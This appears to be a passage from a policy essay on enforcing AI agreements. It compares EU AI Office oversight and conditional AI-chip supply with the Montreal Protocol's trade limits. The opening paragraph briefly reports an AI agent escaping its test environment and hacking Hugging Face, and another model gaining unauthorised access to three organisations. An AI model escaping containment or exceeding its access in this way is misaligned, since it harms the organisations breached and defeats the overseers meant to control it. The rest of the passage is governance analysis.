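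The first hard cases involved two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, describes the AI Office's requests about an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

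These cases show why the AI Office can't treat a signature as a reason not to investigate. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If most of them were examining non-signatories, few would be left to investigate incidents like these. The cases don't show that signatories are riskier than other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models, and they had disclosed documents about the incidents. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving one of Meta's models.

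### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade

Governments have sometimes restricted trade to persuade other states to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 its members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting to them. Members also agreed to ban imports of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. These bans were stricter than Europe's carbon border charge, which only makes some imports more expensive.

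The treaty had an exception similar to the EU's "other adequate means". A state outside the treaty could keep trading if the members determined from data it submitted that it was obeying the same limits.

The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade limits worked because they gave each state more reason to join as others did. Suppose a country's trade in the affected goods is worth 30 a year and complying with the treaty costs 6. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members. If it joins, it pays 6 and loses its trade with non-members. When members account for half of its trade, staying out costs 15 and joining costs 21, so it stays out. At 70%, staying out costs 21 and joining costs 15, so it joins. The two options cost the same at 60%.

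Such a ban can backfire if it starts with too few members. To prevent this, the Montreal Protocol was set to take effect only after at least 11 states, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. A website takes a similar precaution when it waits for a high signing rate before refusing anyone.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but the trade limits were not the only reason. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also created a fund to help those countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help.

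### Could chip supply play the same role?

States that make advanced AI chips could agree to sell them only to states that accept verification. They would have a strong position because few companies make the chips, the memory and the manufacturing equipment. Harack and colleagues point out that chips, as physical objects, are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. A country that wanted large data centres but could not make its own chips would have a good reason to accept verification.

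The offer would be much weaker for China, the state that matters most to many proposed agreements. China already makes AI chips, though less advanced ones, and losing access to foreign chips gives it a stronger reason to improve them. Those chips might never produce attestations that outsiders trust. The policy could therefore reduce the suppliers' influence while increasing the computing power that nobody outside China can check.

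Substitutes for CFCs also let countries keep their refrigerators, soon at little extra cost. Chips have no equivalent substitute, so a country that accepted limits on AI training might give up military or economic advantages for as long as the agreement lasted. It would also have to believe that joining would get it the chips. The United States already restricts chip exports for its own security, so other governments might suspect that it would find a new reason to refuse to sell to them. A credible offer would need published conditions and a commitment that any state meeting them could buy chips.

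Suppliers also take a risk, because a state could join, import chips for several years and then leave with a large stock. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, but only if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Delivering the chips in smaller batches would limit the loss if a member left, though it would not recover the chips already delivered.

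Chip smuggling would be a more serious problem than CFC smuggling was. A black market in CFCs emerged in the 1990s, but the treaty could succeed despite some cheating because damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions. In the earlier example, about 29,000 unmonitored chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, so smuggling a tiny share of total sales might be enough to defeat a limit on training. A non-member could also remotely rent chips inside a member state unless the agreement covered cloud services.

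Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They needed no declaration from the factories responsible. No instrument can measure the world's total AI training in that way, and nothing in a finished model's files reliably shows which chips trained it. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar difficulty when they considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible.

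Conditional chip supply therefore looks most promising for countries that depend on imports and mainly want AI for civilian use. Suppliers could copy the Montreal Protocol's exception and sell to a state that stays out for political reasons but lets inspectors count its chips. If they refused to sell to such a state, it would have less reason to let inspectors in.
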